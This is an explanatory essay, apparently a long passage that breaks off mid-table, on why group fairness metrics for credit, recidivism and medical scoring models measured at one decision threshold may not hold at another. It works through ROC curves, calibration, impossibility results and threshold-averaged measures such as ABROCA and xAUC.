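# Why fairness measured at one decision threshold may fail at another, and what this means for choosing hyperparameters

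## Scores, decision thresholds and how a model is usually tuned

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use statistical models to sort people. The model gives each person a numerical score, and the organisation picks a cut-off, called the threshold. People who score above the threshold get one decision, such as a loan or further tests, and everyone else gets the other. Group fairness metrics compare these decisions across groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. The common metrics count decisions, so they depend on the threshold as well as on the model.

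Suppose a bank trains forty versions of a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, and wants to keep the fairest. It tests each version on past applicants whose outcomes it knows. For each of two ethnic groups, it calculates the share of good payers who would have got a loan if everyone scoring above 0.5 were approved. The two shares are almost equal for one version, so the bank keeps it. Six months later, defaults are higher than planned, and the risk department raises the cut-off to 0.7. The model is the same, but the set of people who get loans has changed, and the bank has compared the two groups only at 0.5.

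*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) motivates its research with the example of a bank that must choose its scoring model before it knows the threshold it will lend at, because its appetite for risk may change. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes roughly this practice in its manual for examiners of credit card lenders, in the chapter *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), which still includes text from March 2007. A bank sets its cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad accounts. If its scoring model starts to perform worse, the bank can narrow its market, buy or build a new model, or move the cut-off to hold losses at a target rate. The FDIC lists moving the cut-off among the most common adjustments, and often the easiest. Banks also lower their cut-offs when they want to grow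 and will accept more losses.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

In the bank's case, a "positive" is a person who repays, and a positive decision is a loan. Every applicant falls into one of four cells. A true positive gets a loan and repays it, and a false positive gets a loan and defaults. A false negative is refused but would have repaid, and a true negative is refused and would have defaulted. The table below uses invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 applicants, all judged at the same cut-off.

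| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 600 | 300 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 200 | 100 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 50 | 60 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 150 | 540 |
| Base rate | 80% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 65% | 36% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 10% |
| Precision | 92% | 83% |

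The base rate is the share of actual positives, here repayers, in a group. It is 800 of 1,000 in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B, and it doesn't depend on the model. The selection rate is the share of the group that gets a loan, 650 of 1,000 in A and 360 of 1,000 in B. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of repayers who get a loan, 600 of 800 in A and 300 of 400 in B. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get a loan, 50 of 200 in A and 60 of 600 in B. Precision is the share of approved loans that are repaid, 600 of 650 in A and 300 of 360 in B.

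Three fairness criteria follow from these rates.

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. The table fails it by 29 percentage points.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. The table meets it exactly.
- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The table fails it, because a defaulter in group A is two and a half times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in group B.

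Real models rarely achieve exact equality, so developers report a gap. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (Chen and Wu, 2020) measures departure from equalized odds as the average of the two gaps, which here is (0 + 15) / 2 = 7.5 points.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the second and third criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly to fix two problems with demographic parity. First, demographic parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, it rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 80% of group A and 40% of group B, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds.

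Requiring equal error rates also has its critics. In the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that when base rates differ, even the best achievable predictor will generally have different error rates in different groups, so forcing the rates to be equal can make the model worse for some people. They reply that unequal error rates show whom the mistakes harm. This doesn't settle which criterion a lender should use, but the threshold problem arises with any of them.

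A real bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so two of the four cells in the table are partly guesswork. Credit modellers fill them in by assumption, which they call reject inferencing, according to the FDIC. Many credit models also use the opposite labels, so that "positive" means the applicant will default and a positive decision is a refusal. False positives and false negatives then swap places, which *Classification* lists as a frequent source of confusion.

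When the bank raises its cut-off, the selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate can only fall or stay the same, because each counts people who score above the cut-off. Precision usually rises, but not always. How far a group's rates fall depends on how many of its members score between the old cut-off and the new one. This is why Chen and Wu warn that a classifier trained for parity may be fair only at its default threshold.

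### ROC curves, AUC and calibration

Every measure in the table is threshold-dependent, so the bank has to recalculate it if the threshold changes. Threshold-free metrics are calculated from the scores themselves or across all thresholds.

The best-known measure starts from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis as the threshold is lowered. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the bank refuses everyone, to the top right, where the bank approves everyone. Each group has its own curve, and the table gives one point on each, (0.25, 0.75) for group A and (0.10, 0.75) for group B. These points show where the groups are at the bank's operating point, meaning the threshold in use and the error rates that follow from it.

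The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the whole curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the bank's scores lie between 0 and 1 and it squared them all, their order would stay the same, so the ROC curve and the AUC would not change, but fewer people would score above 0.5.

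Calibration concerns the scores' values rather than their order. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, a share *s* of the people who score *s* are actual positives. If the score is calibrated for group B, for example, 70% of its applicants who score 0.7 repay. Ordinary training often gets close to this even when calibration isn't an explicit goal. *Classification* reports a test in which a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, predicted income from US census survey data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

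Calibration does not guarantee equal error rates or equal precision across groups. Hardt and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group will in general violate equalized odds. The scores behind the table could be calibrated in both groups and still give precisions of 92% and 83%, because group A's approved applicants would, on average, score further above the cut-off.

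Many commercial scores are not probabilities. According to the FDIC, most credit scores only rank people by risk, and a lender has to work out the default rate at each score for its own customers. Hardt and colleagues matched scores to default rates using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans, which corresponded to an 82% chance that the person would not default on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

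### Where 0.5 comes from

The bank in the opening case compared its forty models at 0.5. That number has a justification, and the justification rests on two conditions.

Take an applicant whose true probability of repaying is *p*. Let a false positive cost *F* and a false negative cost *M*, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Approving the applicant has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Refusing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Approval is cheaper when *p* is above

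*F* / (*F* + *M*).

A threshold of 0.5 is optimal, and gives the fewest errors overall, when the scores are true probabilities and both kinds of error are equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general formula for the optimal threshold and observes that standard learning algorithms, which are designed to maximize accuracy, use 0.5 implicitly.

Lending does not meet the second condition, because a lender loses the principal when a borrower defaults but only the profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. In the credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues, the lender breaks even at an 18% default rate, so a false positive costs 82/18 times as much as a false negative, and the formula gives a threshold of 82 / (82 + 18) = 0.82. In medicine, a false negative is usually the worse error. Doctors looking for tumours accept many false alarms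 to avoid missing a cancer, so their threshold should be well below 0.5.

The first condition often fails too. Elkan's example is the naive Bayes classifier, which tends to rank cases in the right order but push its probabilities much too close to 0 or 1. He advises choosing the threshold by testing candidates on data.

The default cut-off persists largely because software supplies it. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, the command that returns a yes-or-no prediction applies a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to the probability. The library's own guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, calls such fixed rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". A fairness metric calculated from those predictions measures fairness at 0.5, whether or not the user chose that cut-off.

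### Train, compare, keep one, then move the threshold

A developer first lists values to try for the hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the type of model, the depth of its decision trees and the weight of a penalty for unfairness. Each combination of values is one configuration. The developer trains a model for each configuration, uses it to score validation data kept out of training, and compares the results, typically on accuracy or AUC and, if fairness is a concern, on one of the gaps above. The developer chooses the best configuration and only then sets the threshold, usually to meet an outside requirement, such as precision of at least 90%, recall of at least 95% in a cancer clinic, or a fraud team's limit of 200 investigations a week.

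It makes sense to set the threshold after training because changing it takes almost no computation, whereas retraining the model takes a lot. Requirements can also change after training, as they did at the bank. In 2001, Elkan similarly recommended learning a classifier from the data as they stand, then using its probability estimates to work out the best decisions.

An example in scikit-learn's documentation, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, shows how far tuning can move the threshold. It uses a German data set of 1,000 credit customers, 700 good and 300 bad. "Positive" means bad credit, and missing a bad customer costs five times as much as turning away a good one. At a threshold of 0.5, the model's errors on the test data have a total cost of 209. The developers then look for the threshold with the lowest cost by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains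 on part of the data and checks on the rest. The resulting threshold is 0.03, which reduces the cost by about a third, to 143.

By the formula, the threshold should have been 1 / (1 + 5), or about 0.17. The search chose a much lower one, which suggests that the model's scores are poor probabilities, that a few hundred cases are too few to estimate the threshold precisely, or possibly both. When the developers skipped cross-validation and tuned the threshold on the model's training data, they got 0.25, which they attributed to overfitting.

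Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.03 does not change the ROC curve, since the model is the same, but it labels a much larger share of customers as bad. The example does not measure fairness, although the data include each customer's age and whether they are a foreign worker. If the developers had measured a gap between foreign and other workers at 0.5, the result would apply to decisions that the lender no longer makes.

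Research on fairness does not always cover this last step. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which presents a training method for fairness across many small subgroups, fixes the threshold at one half before training and gives the two conditions above as the reason. That is consistent if the organisation will use one half. The paper also reports results at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, but with the model retrained for these, whereas the bank changed the threshold without retraining. *CAFP* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting a finished model's scores, is closer to the bank's situation. It checks fairness at 25 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99 because, it says, thresholds in deployment may vary or need tuning.

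*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports that, as the threshold rose in its experiments, the gap between groups in false positive rates approached zero while the gap in false negative rates approached one. Because the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, the model severely violated equal opportunity at those high thresholds. A developer who measured only false positive rates would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

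The bank's problem is therefore a general one. Developers compare models using fairness measured at one threshold, often the default, and organisations then make decisions at another. How much can they infer about the fairness of the model in use from the fairness measured when it was chosen?

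## Why equal rates at one threshold need not hold at another

Equal rates at one threshold are weak evidence of equal rates at another. If each group's scores are drawn as a histogram with total area 1, the group's selection rate at a threshold *t* is the area to the right of *t*. Demographic parity at *t* means that this area is the same for both groups, and histograms with quite different shapes can have equal areas to the right of one threshold but not another. Chen and Wu give this as the reason changing the threshold so easily destroys parity.

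Suppose the bank's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for group A, and between 0.25 and 0.75 for group B. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves half of each group. At 0.7, it approves 30% of group A but only 10% of group B, because only the scores between 0.7 and 0.75, a tenth of group B's range, are above the threshold. At 0.3, it approves 70% of group A and 90% of group B, so group A now has the lower approval rate. A developer who knew only the rates at 0.5 could not have predicted which group would be approved less often at another threshold, or how large the gap would be.

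When the bank raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, it rejects everyone who scores in between, which is 20% of group A and 40% of group B. Since the two groups had equal selection rates at 0.5, their rates now differ by 20 percentage points. This gap can't be calculated from the selection rates at 0.5, because those rates don't distinguish a score of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

This can happen even when the model has no fault. The scores in both groups average 0.5. Suppose that half of each group would repay and that the scores are calibrated within each group. The probabilities are then correct, but the model has less information about group B, so it gives fewer of its members a score near 0 or 1.

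The same reasoning applies to true and false positive rates, but with separate histograms for repayers and defaulters. The true positive rate is the area above *t* in the repayers' histogram, and the false positive rate is the area above *t* in the defaulters' histogram. In the example, calibration means that a share *s* of the people who score *s* are repayers, which determines both histograms. For thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75, the true positive rate is 1 − *t*² in group A and 2 × (0.5625 − *t*²) in group B.

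| Threshold | Selection rate, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% / 90% | 91% / 94.5% | 49% / 85.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% / 50% | 75% / 62.5% | 25% / 37.5% |
| 0.7 | 30% / 10% | 51% / 14.5% | 9% / 5.5% |

Demographic parity holds at a threshold of 0.5, equal opportunity at about 0.35, and equal false positive rates at about 0.65. Equalized odds holds only at 0 and 1, where everyone gets the same decision. So the fairness of this model depends on both the threshold and the metric, even though base rates are equal and every score is accurate.

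Precision can also be equal at one threshold and unequal at another, as it was for COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed 6,150 Black and white defendants whom it scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Here a "positive" is a person who reoffends, and a positive decision is a high-risk label. Precision was about equal for the two races when "high risk" meant a score above 4, or above any higher cut-off, but not at lower cut-offs. False positive and false negative rates differed by race across the range of cut-offs. It is therefore useful to define equal precision, equal error rates and equal selection rates as properties of a score *at a threshold*, as Chouldechova does.

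### The condition for parity at every threshold

Chen and Wu call a model threshold invariant if it meets demographic parity, or equalized odds, at every threshold. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) notes that Jiang and colleagues call demographic parity at every threshold strong demographic parity. A score that is fair at every threshold is appealing because practitioners could move the threshold without retraining, as Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022).

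Demographic parity holds at every threshold exactly when the two groups have the same distribution of scores. If the distributions are the same, the same share of each group scores above any threshold *t*. Conversely, suppose the shares above *t* are equal for every *t*. The share of a group that scores between any two values is the share above the lower value minus the share above the higher one, so it is also equal across groups. Two distributions that put equal shares in every interval are the same.

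Chen and Wu state only that equal distributions are sufficient for equal rates at every threshold. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give a related result for continuous scores, that the gap in selection rates averaged over all thresholds is zero if and only if the distributions are equal.

For equal opportunity, the proof applies to repayers alone. For equalized odds, it applies twice, so repayers in group A must have the same score distribution as repayers in group B, and defaulters the same as defaulters. This does not bring demographic parity with it. A group's selection rate is

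base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

With base rates of 80% and 40%, as in the lending table above, a model with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25% in both groups would select 65% of group A and 45% of group B.

If a bank is sure its threshold will stay between 0.6 and 0.8, it needs only equal selection rates at 0.8 and equal shares of each group in every interval between 0.6 and 0.8. The groups' score distributions can otherwise differ outside that range. Testing a finite number of thresholds within the range doesn't establish that selection rates are equal throughout it, because the rates can match at every tested threshold and differ in between.

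### How large the gap can become

Two groups are unlikely to have exactly equal distributions in real data, but Chen and Wu derive a bound on the gap when the distributions are nearly equal. Here *f*(*s*) is a group's probability density at score *s*, roughly the height of its histogram there, and ε is the largest difference between the two groups' densities at any score.

The gap in selection rates at *t* is the difference between two areas that both run from *t* to 1. The heights never differ by more than ε, and the interval is 1 − *t* wide, so the gap is at most ε × (1 − *t*). Now look at refusals. In each group, the approved and refused shares add up to 1, so the gap in refusals is the same size as the gap in approvals. Refusals are the areas from 0 to *t*, and by the same argument their gap is at most ε × *t*. Both limits apply, which gives

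gap at *t* ≤ ε × min(*t*, 1 − *t*).

The right-hand side is largest at *t* = 0.5, where it equals ε / 2. For equalized odds, Chen and Wu apply the argument separately to actual positives and actual negatives and average the two results. If ε₁ and ε₀ are the largest differences in height among positives and among negatives, the average gap is at most ½ × (ε₀ + ε₁) × min(*t*, 1 − *t*).

In the example, group A's histogram has height 1 throughout. Group B's has height 2 between 0.25 and 0.75 and height 0 elsewhere. The heights differ by 1 everywhere, so ε = 1. At a threshold of 0.75, the bank approves 25% of group A and nobody in group B, so the gap is 25 points, which equals the bound. At 0.5, the bound is 50 points but the gap is zero.

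The bound is loose there because it makes no use of what the developer measured. It is easy to put that back. Moving the threshold from *t*₀ to *t* changes the gap only through people who score between the two, and in that interval the areas differ by at most ε × |*t* − *t*₀|. Therefore

gap at *t* ≤ gap at *t*₀ + ε × |*t* − *t*₀|.

Chen and Wu's bound is the special case that starts from a threshold of 0 or 1, where the gap is zero because everyone gets the same decision. If the rates are equal at 0.5, moving the threshold to 0.7 can create a gap of at most 1 × 0.2, or 20 percentage points, which is the gap in the example. A fairness measurement at one threshold therefore limits the gap at nearby thresholds, and the limit depends on how far the threshold moves and how different the distributions are.

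How much Chen and Wu's bound guarantees depends on ε, which can be large. No gap can exceed 100 points, so at a threshold of 0.5 the bound is useless once ε reaches 2. If a group's scores all lie within a band 0.1 wide, as they might in a model of a rare disease, its histogram has an average height of 10 there. Whole-number scores, like those from COMPAS, have no density, and moving the threshold by one step can reclassify a large share of a group. A developer who knows the likely new threshold would do better to ignore ε and count how many people in each group score between the old threshold and the new one. For selection rates, the developer can do this without knowing who repaid.

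A small gap near either end of the scale can also be misleading. At a threshold of 0.9, the gap in the example is only 10 points, compared with 20 at 0.7, but the bank approves 10% of group A and no one from group B.

### The price when base rates differ

The bank could try to make the two score distributions equal. If base rates differ, it has to give up calibration within groups.

When a score is calibrated within a group, a share *s* of the group's members with score *s* are actual positives. The group's mean score therefore equals its base rate, so groups with base rates of 80% and 40% have mean scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Demographic parity at every threshold would require both groups to have the same score distribution, and therefore the same mean, so no calibrated score can achieve it for these groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out the same conflict in *Inherent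 Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, where they define parity as equal average scores.

A person who scores 0.8 gets a loan at 80% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. A group's mean score is therefore its selection rate averaged over all those thresholds. If scores are calibrated, each group's mean score equals its base rate, so group A's selection rate must exceed group B's by 40 points on average, the full difference in base rates. The bank may still find a threshold where the two rates are equal or nearly so, but the gap must then exceed 40 points at some other thresholds.

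Equalized odds at every threshold fares little better. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the mean score of its positives and *x* the mean score of its negatives. The group's overall mean is *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, and calibration makes this equal to *p*. Rearranging gives

*x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If equalized odds held at every threshold, repayers would have the same score distribution in both groups, and so would defaulters. Both groups would then have the same *x* and *y*, so the left-hand side would be the same for both. But the right-hand side is 4 for a base rate of 80% and two-thirds for a base rate of 40%. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1, so *x* = 0, *y* = 1 and the fraction is undefined.

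This is essentially the proof Kleinberg and colleagues give for their main theorem. Their result is stronger than the threshold argument needs, because they require only that positives have the same *average* score in both groups, and likewise negatives, while equalized odds at every threshold requires the whole distributions to match. They also prove that if a score comes close to meeting all three of their conditions, then either the base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect.

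The argument has a narrow exception if only equal opportunity is required. A calibrated score can give groups A and B, with base rates of 80% and 40%, equal true positive rates at every threshold, but only if at least half of group B scores exactly 0. The model would have to give these people no chance of repaying, and all of them would have to default.

Chouldechova's impossibility result concerns a single threshold and has no need of calibration. At any threshold, the four cells of the table of outcomes tie the rates together:

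false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

If two groups have different base rates but equal precision and equal true positive rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. If group B in the lending table matched group A in precision as well as true positive rate, its false positive rate would be about 4%, compared with 25% for group A. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the two groups' error rates had to differ at every cut-off where precision was equal.

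These results allow a calibrated score to have equal error rates at one particular threshold, provided that precision differs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) examines when a calibrated score, used by a rational decision-maker who applies one rule to everyone, leads to decisions with equal error rates, and offers an algorithm for finding such scores. These scores suit an organisation whose threshold is fixed, but one that moves its threshold may lose the equality. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score with equal error rates at the intended threshold must have unequal error rates at some other threshold.

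### Unequal rates and unequal risk

All of this matters only if unequal rates are a sign of unfairness, and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that often they are not. In their view, a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone, which holds everyone to the same standard. If the threshold reflects the costs and benefits of the decision, and these are the same for everyone, it also gives the best decision for each person. Selection rates and error rates will still differ whenever the groups' distributions of true risk differ. These distributions must differ if the base rates do, because a group's base rate is the mean of its risk distribution, whatever information the model uses.

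Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Whether two groups face the same standard depends on how the decision-maker treats people at the margin, close to the threshold. Selection rates and error rates also include people far from the threshold. A gap between groups in these rates may therefore reflect the shapes of the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

In the 2023 text of the same paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues illustrate this with diabetes screening. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes was more common among Asian Americans (11%) than white Americans (9%). Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to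 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a test they should have, and some white Americans would get a test they don't need.

Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar calculation for COMPAS defendants and violent crime, assuming that judges should detain anyone with a risk above 25%. The optimal thresholds for equalizing false positive rates would be 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (These two figures are swapped in the printed text, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter standard.) Less accurate risk estimates can also equalize the rates. When they deliberately blurred the estimates for Black defendants, false positive rates became equal once the AUC for that group had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

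The later text adds a theorem that for almost every pair of risk distributions, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost every", the best single-threshold policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. If so, an accurate model that shows exact parity at 0.5 does so by coincidence, and there is no reason to expect parity at another threshold. The objection therefore strengthens the case against relying on one measurement of parity, even though it also casts doubt on parity as a goal.

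The single-threshold view also has a weakness, because it concerns true risk and organisations have only estimates. Kallus and Zhou (2019) note in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* that nobody can observe how far a score is from a person's true risk, or whether it is further off in one group, because the data record only whether the event happened. Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) are sympathetic to the single-threshold view but face the same problem in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*. They measure infra-marginality as the share of people whose decision differs from the one that a single threshold on true risk would give. In their experiments, putting more weight on group fairness in training increased this share. But for their two real data sets, they had to replace true risk with a model's estimates, using all the available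 features. They concede that where outcomes exist only for people who got a loan or bail, infra-marginality "remains a theoretical concept".

The recorded outcomes may be wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offences, particularly minor ones such as drug use. A model that predicts arrests will overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, and checking its calibration against the same arrest records will not reveal this. They favour predicting violent offences, where they expect less of this bias. They also accept that a single threshold may be the wrong policy when a decision harms some groups more than others, or when it affects people other than the one being judged.

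It also matters who bears the errors, a question Chouldechova took up a year before Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote. Suppose a court gives a longer sentence to everyone above the cut-off and a shorter one to everyone below. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentence then differs between the two races by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. If the sentences differ by 12 months and the gap is 20 points, those in one group serve 2.4 months more on average for crimes they would not have committed. That harm is real even if the gap comes entirely from different risk distributions, and it changes whenever the court moves the cut-off. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, treats differences between groups as open to many different moral objections, and the infra-marginality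 argument answers only some of them.

Whether people see a gap between groups as fair seems to depend on its cause. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-prediction models for two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when models trained on each group separately did equally well, or when they had no such information. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate a joint model as fairer if it kept the difference. The paper reports that they were less accepting of differences they blamed on biased or imbalanced data, although its abstract also reports stronger support for differences that fitted an imbalance in the data. The participants came largely from a university's engineering and student lists and from data-science groups on LinkedIn, and they judged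 accuracy rather than decisions at a threshold, so the study is weak evidence about what the public would accept from a bank.

It also matters why group B's scores in the uniform example bunch between 0.25 and 0.75. At a threshold of 0.7, the bank approves 30% of group A and 10% of group B. This seems to meet Corbett-Davies and Goel's standard, because everyone with the same score gets the same decision. But they also describe how a bank could discriminate using calibrated scores, by rating applicants on neighbourhood alone and ignoring their income and credit history, as in the illegal practice of redlining. Creditworthy people in poorer areas would then get middling scores and fall below a high threshold. Group B's scores might bunch for that reason, or because its members' prospects really are harder to predict from anything a lender could know. The selection rates are the same in both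 cases, so the bank can tell them apart only by looking for better information about group B.

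## What fairness measures averaged over all thresholds can and cannot promise

A bank that doesn't know its future threshold could compare its forty models on a measure that needs no threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes several. If such a measure is zero for a model, what does that imply about the model's decisions at the threshold the bank ends up using?

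Different fairness measures averaged over all thresholds guarantee different things. In the table below, A⁺ and A⁻ are the scores of a randomly chosen repayer and a randomly chosen defaulter in group A, B⁺ and B⁻ are the corresponding scores in group B, and P means probability. The last column uses the calibrated example from the previous section, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0.25 and 0.75 in group B.

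| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in within-group AUC | P(A⁺ > A⁻) − P(B⁺ > B⁻) | 5/6 − 2/3 = 0.17 |
| ABROCA | Area between the two groups' ROC curves | 0.17 |
| xAUC gap | P(A⁺ > B⁻) − P(B⁺ > A⁻) | 0.77 − 0.77 = 0 |
| Average equality gap (positives) | ½ − P(A⁺ > B⁺) | −0.19 |
| Distributional Parity (selection rates) | Mean size of the gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1 | 0.125 |

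At a threshold of 0.7 in this example, the bank approves 51% of group A's repayers and 14.5% of group B's, even though the xAUC gap is zero.

### Equally good rankings, different thresholds

Equal within-group AUCs mean that the score is equally good at ranking repayers above defaulters inside each group. Two groups can have equal AUCs and quite different ROC curves, because one curve may be higher at low false positive rates and the other at high ones, and the differences then cancel. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, often saw curves cross in models that predict which students will drop out of online courses. They proposed the absolute between-ROC area, or ABROCA, which counts every difference as positive:

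ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |*R*_A(*x*) − *R*_B(*x*)| d*x*.

Here *R*_A(*x*) is the true positive rate in group A when its false positive rate is *x*. If the curves never cross, ABROCA equals the size of the AUC gap, as in the table. In simulations, *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) found that the two values converge as sample sizes grow and AUC differences widen.

Gardner and colleagues write ABROCA's integral as if it ran over thresholds. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating AI Group Fairness*, write it over false positive rates, which is what an area between ROC curves requires. The difference matters because ABROCA compares the groups at equal false positive rates, and a shared threshold rarely produces them. In the example, group A's ROC curve is above group B's throughout, yet at a shared threshold of 0.3 the bank approves 94.5% of group B's repayers and only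 91% of group A's.

If ABROCA is zero, the bank can reach the same combinations of true and false positive rates in both groups, but it may need a different threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues call such ROC curves "matching", and reserve "identical" for curves where each threshold gives both groups the same true and false positive rates.

They build an example of the difference. Start with a score that averages 1 among repayers and −1 among defaulters in both groups, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1. It meets equalized odds at every threshold. Now add 1 to every score in group A and subtract 1 from every score in group B. The order within each group stays the same, so the ROC curves still coincide, both AUCs are 0.92 and ABROCA is zero. At a shared threshold of 0, the results are:

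| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2% |

Hardt and colleagues chose base rates of 88% and 12% so that the shifted score would be the best possible predictor given the available information, and so that a given score would imply the same chance of repaying in both groups. Thresholds of 1 for group A and −1 for group B would restore equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16% in each group. However, Gardner and colleagues point out that people commonly reject separate thresholds as discriminatory.

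The same distinction affects how to read a plot of ROC curves. In one business course, the curves for men and women met at four points, which Gardner and colleagues describe as thresholds where the model achieves equalized odds. If the model uses one threshold for everyone, that is true only if both groups reach the point at the same threshold, and an ordinary ROC plot doesn't show thresholds. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, says ABROCA reveals where a model favours one group at specific thresholds, but a single number for the whole area can't show that. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos show two pairs of curves with similar ABROCA values, though the curves in one pair have similar shapes and those in the other have different slopes.

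*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that track what students know, reports ABROCA and each group's AUC together with gaps in selection rates and error rates at a threshold of 0.5. Using both averaged measures and a check at one threshold is more informative than using either alone, but all of these gaps can be zero while a large gap remains at another threshold.

For example, suppose the model has equally good information about both groups but halves the distance between each of group B's scores and 0.5, so that group B's scores again fall between 0.25 and 0.75. The halving keeps the scores in the same order, so the two groups' ROC curves are identical. At a threshold of 0.5, it changes no decisions, and both groups have a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%. At a threshold of 0.7, the true positive rate is 51% in group A and 19% in group B.

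ABROCA alone is also a poor guide to choosing a model, because a useless score can have a low ABROCA. If scores are random noise in both groups, both ROC curves lie on the diagonal and the area between them is zero. Gardner and colleagues tested five dropout models on 44 courses. The naive Bayes model had the lowest mean ABROCA, 0.018, but its mean AUC was only 0.56, barely better than guessing. A classification tree had a mean ABROCA of 0.028 and the highest mean AUC, 0.72. A developer who minimized ABROCA over these five would have picked the least accurate model. Small samples can also produce large ABROCA values by chance.

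### Ranking people across groups

A lender or court that uses one threshold for everyone also compares people from different groups, and within-group AUC does not measure those comparisons. To measure them, Kallus and Zhou proposed cross-group AUC (xAUC), the probability that a positive from one group scores higher than a negative from the other. Their main example is COMPAS. After the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's error rates were unequal, its maker cited equal within-group AUCs as evidence of fairness.

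Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on data from 6,167 defendants, using details such as age and prior arrests, to get a finer-grained score than the commercial COMPAS scores. Their labels are the reverse of those used earlier for COMPAS. A positive is a person who did not reoffend within two years, a negative is a person who reoffended violently, and a high score is good for the defendant. Each number below is the probability that the score ranks a positive above a negative.

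| Person who did not reoffend | Violent reoffender | Probability of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.737 |
| White | White | 0.701 |
| Black | White | 0.604 |
| White | Black | 0.813 |

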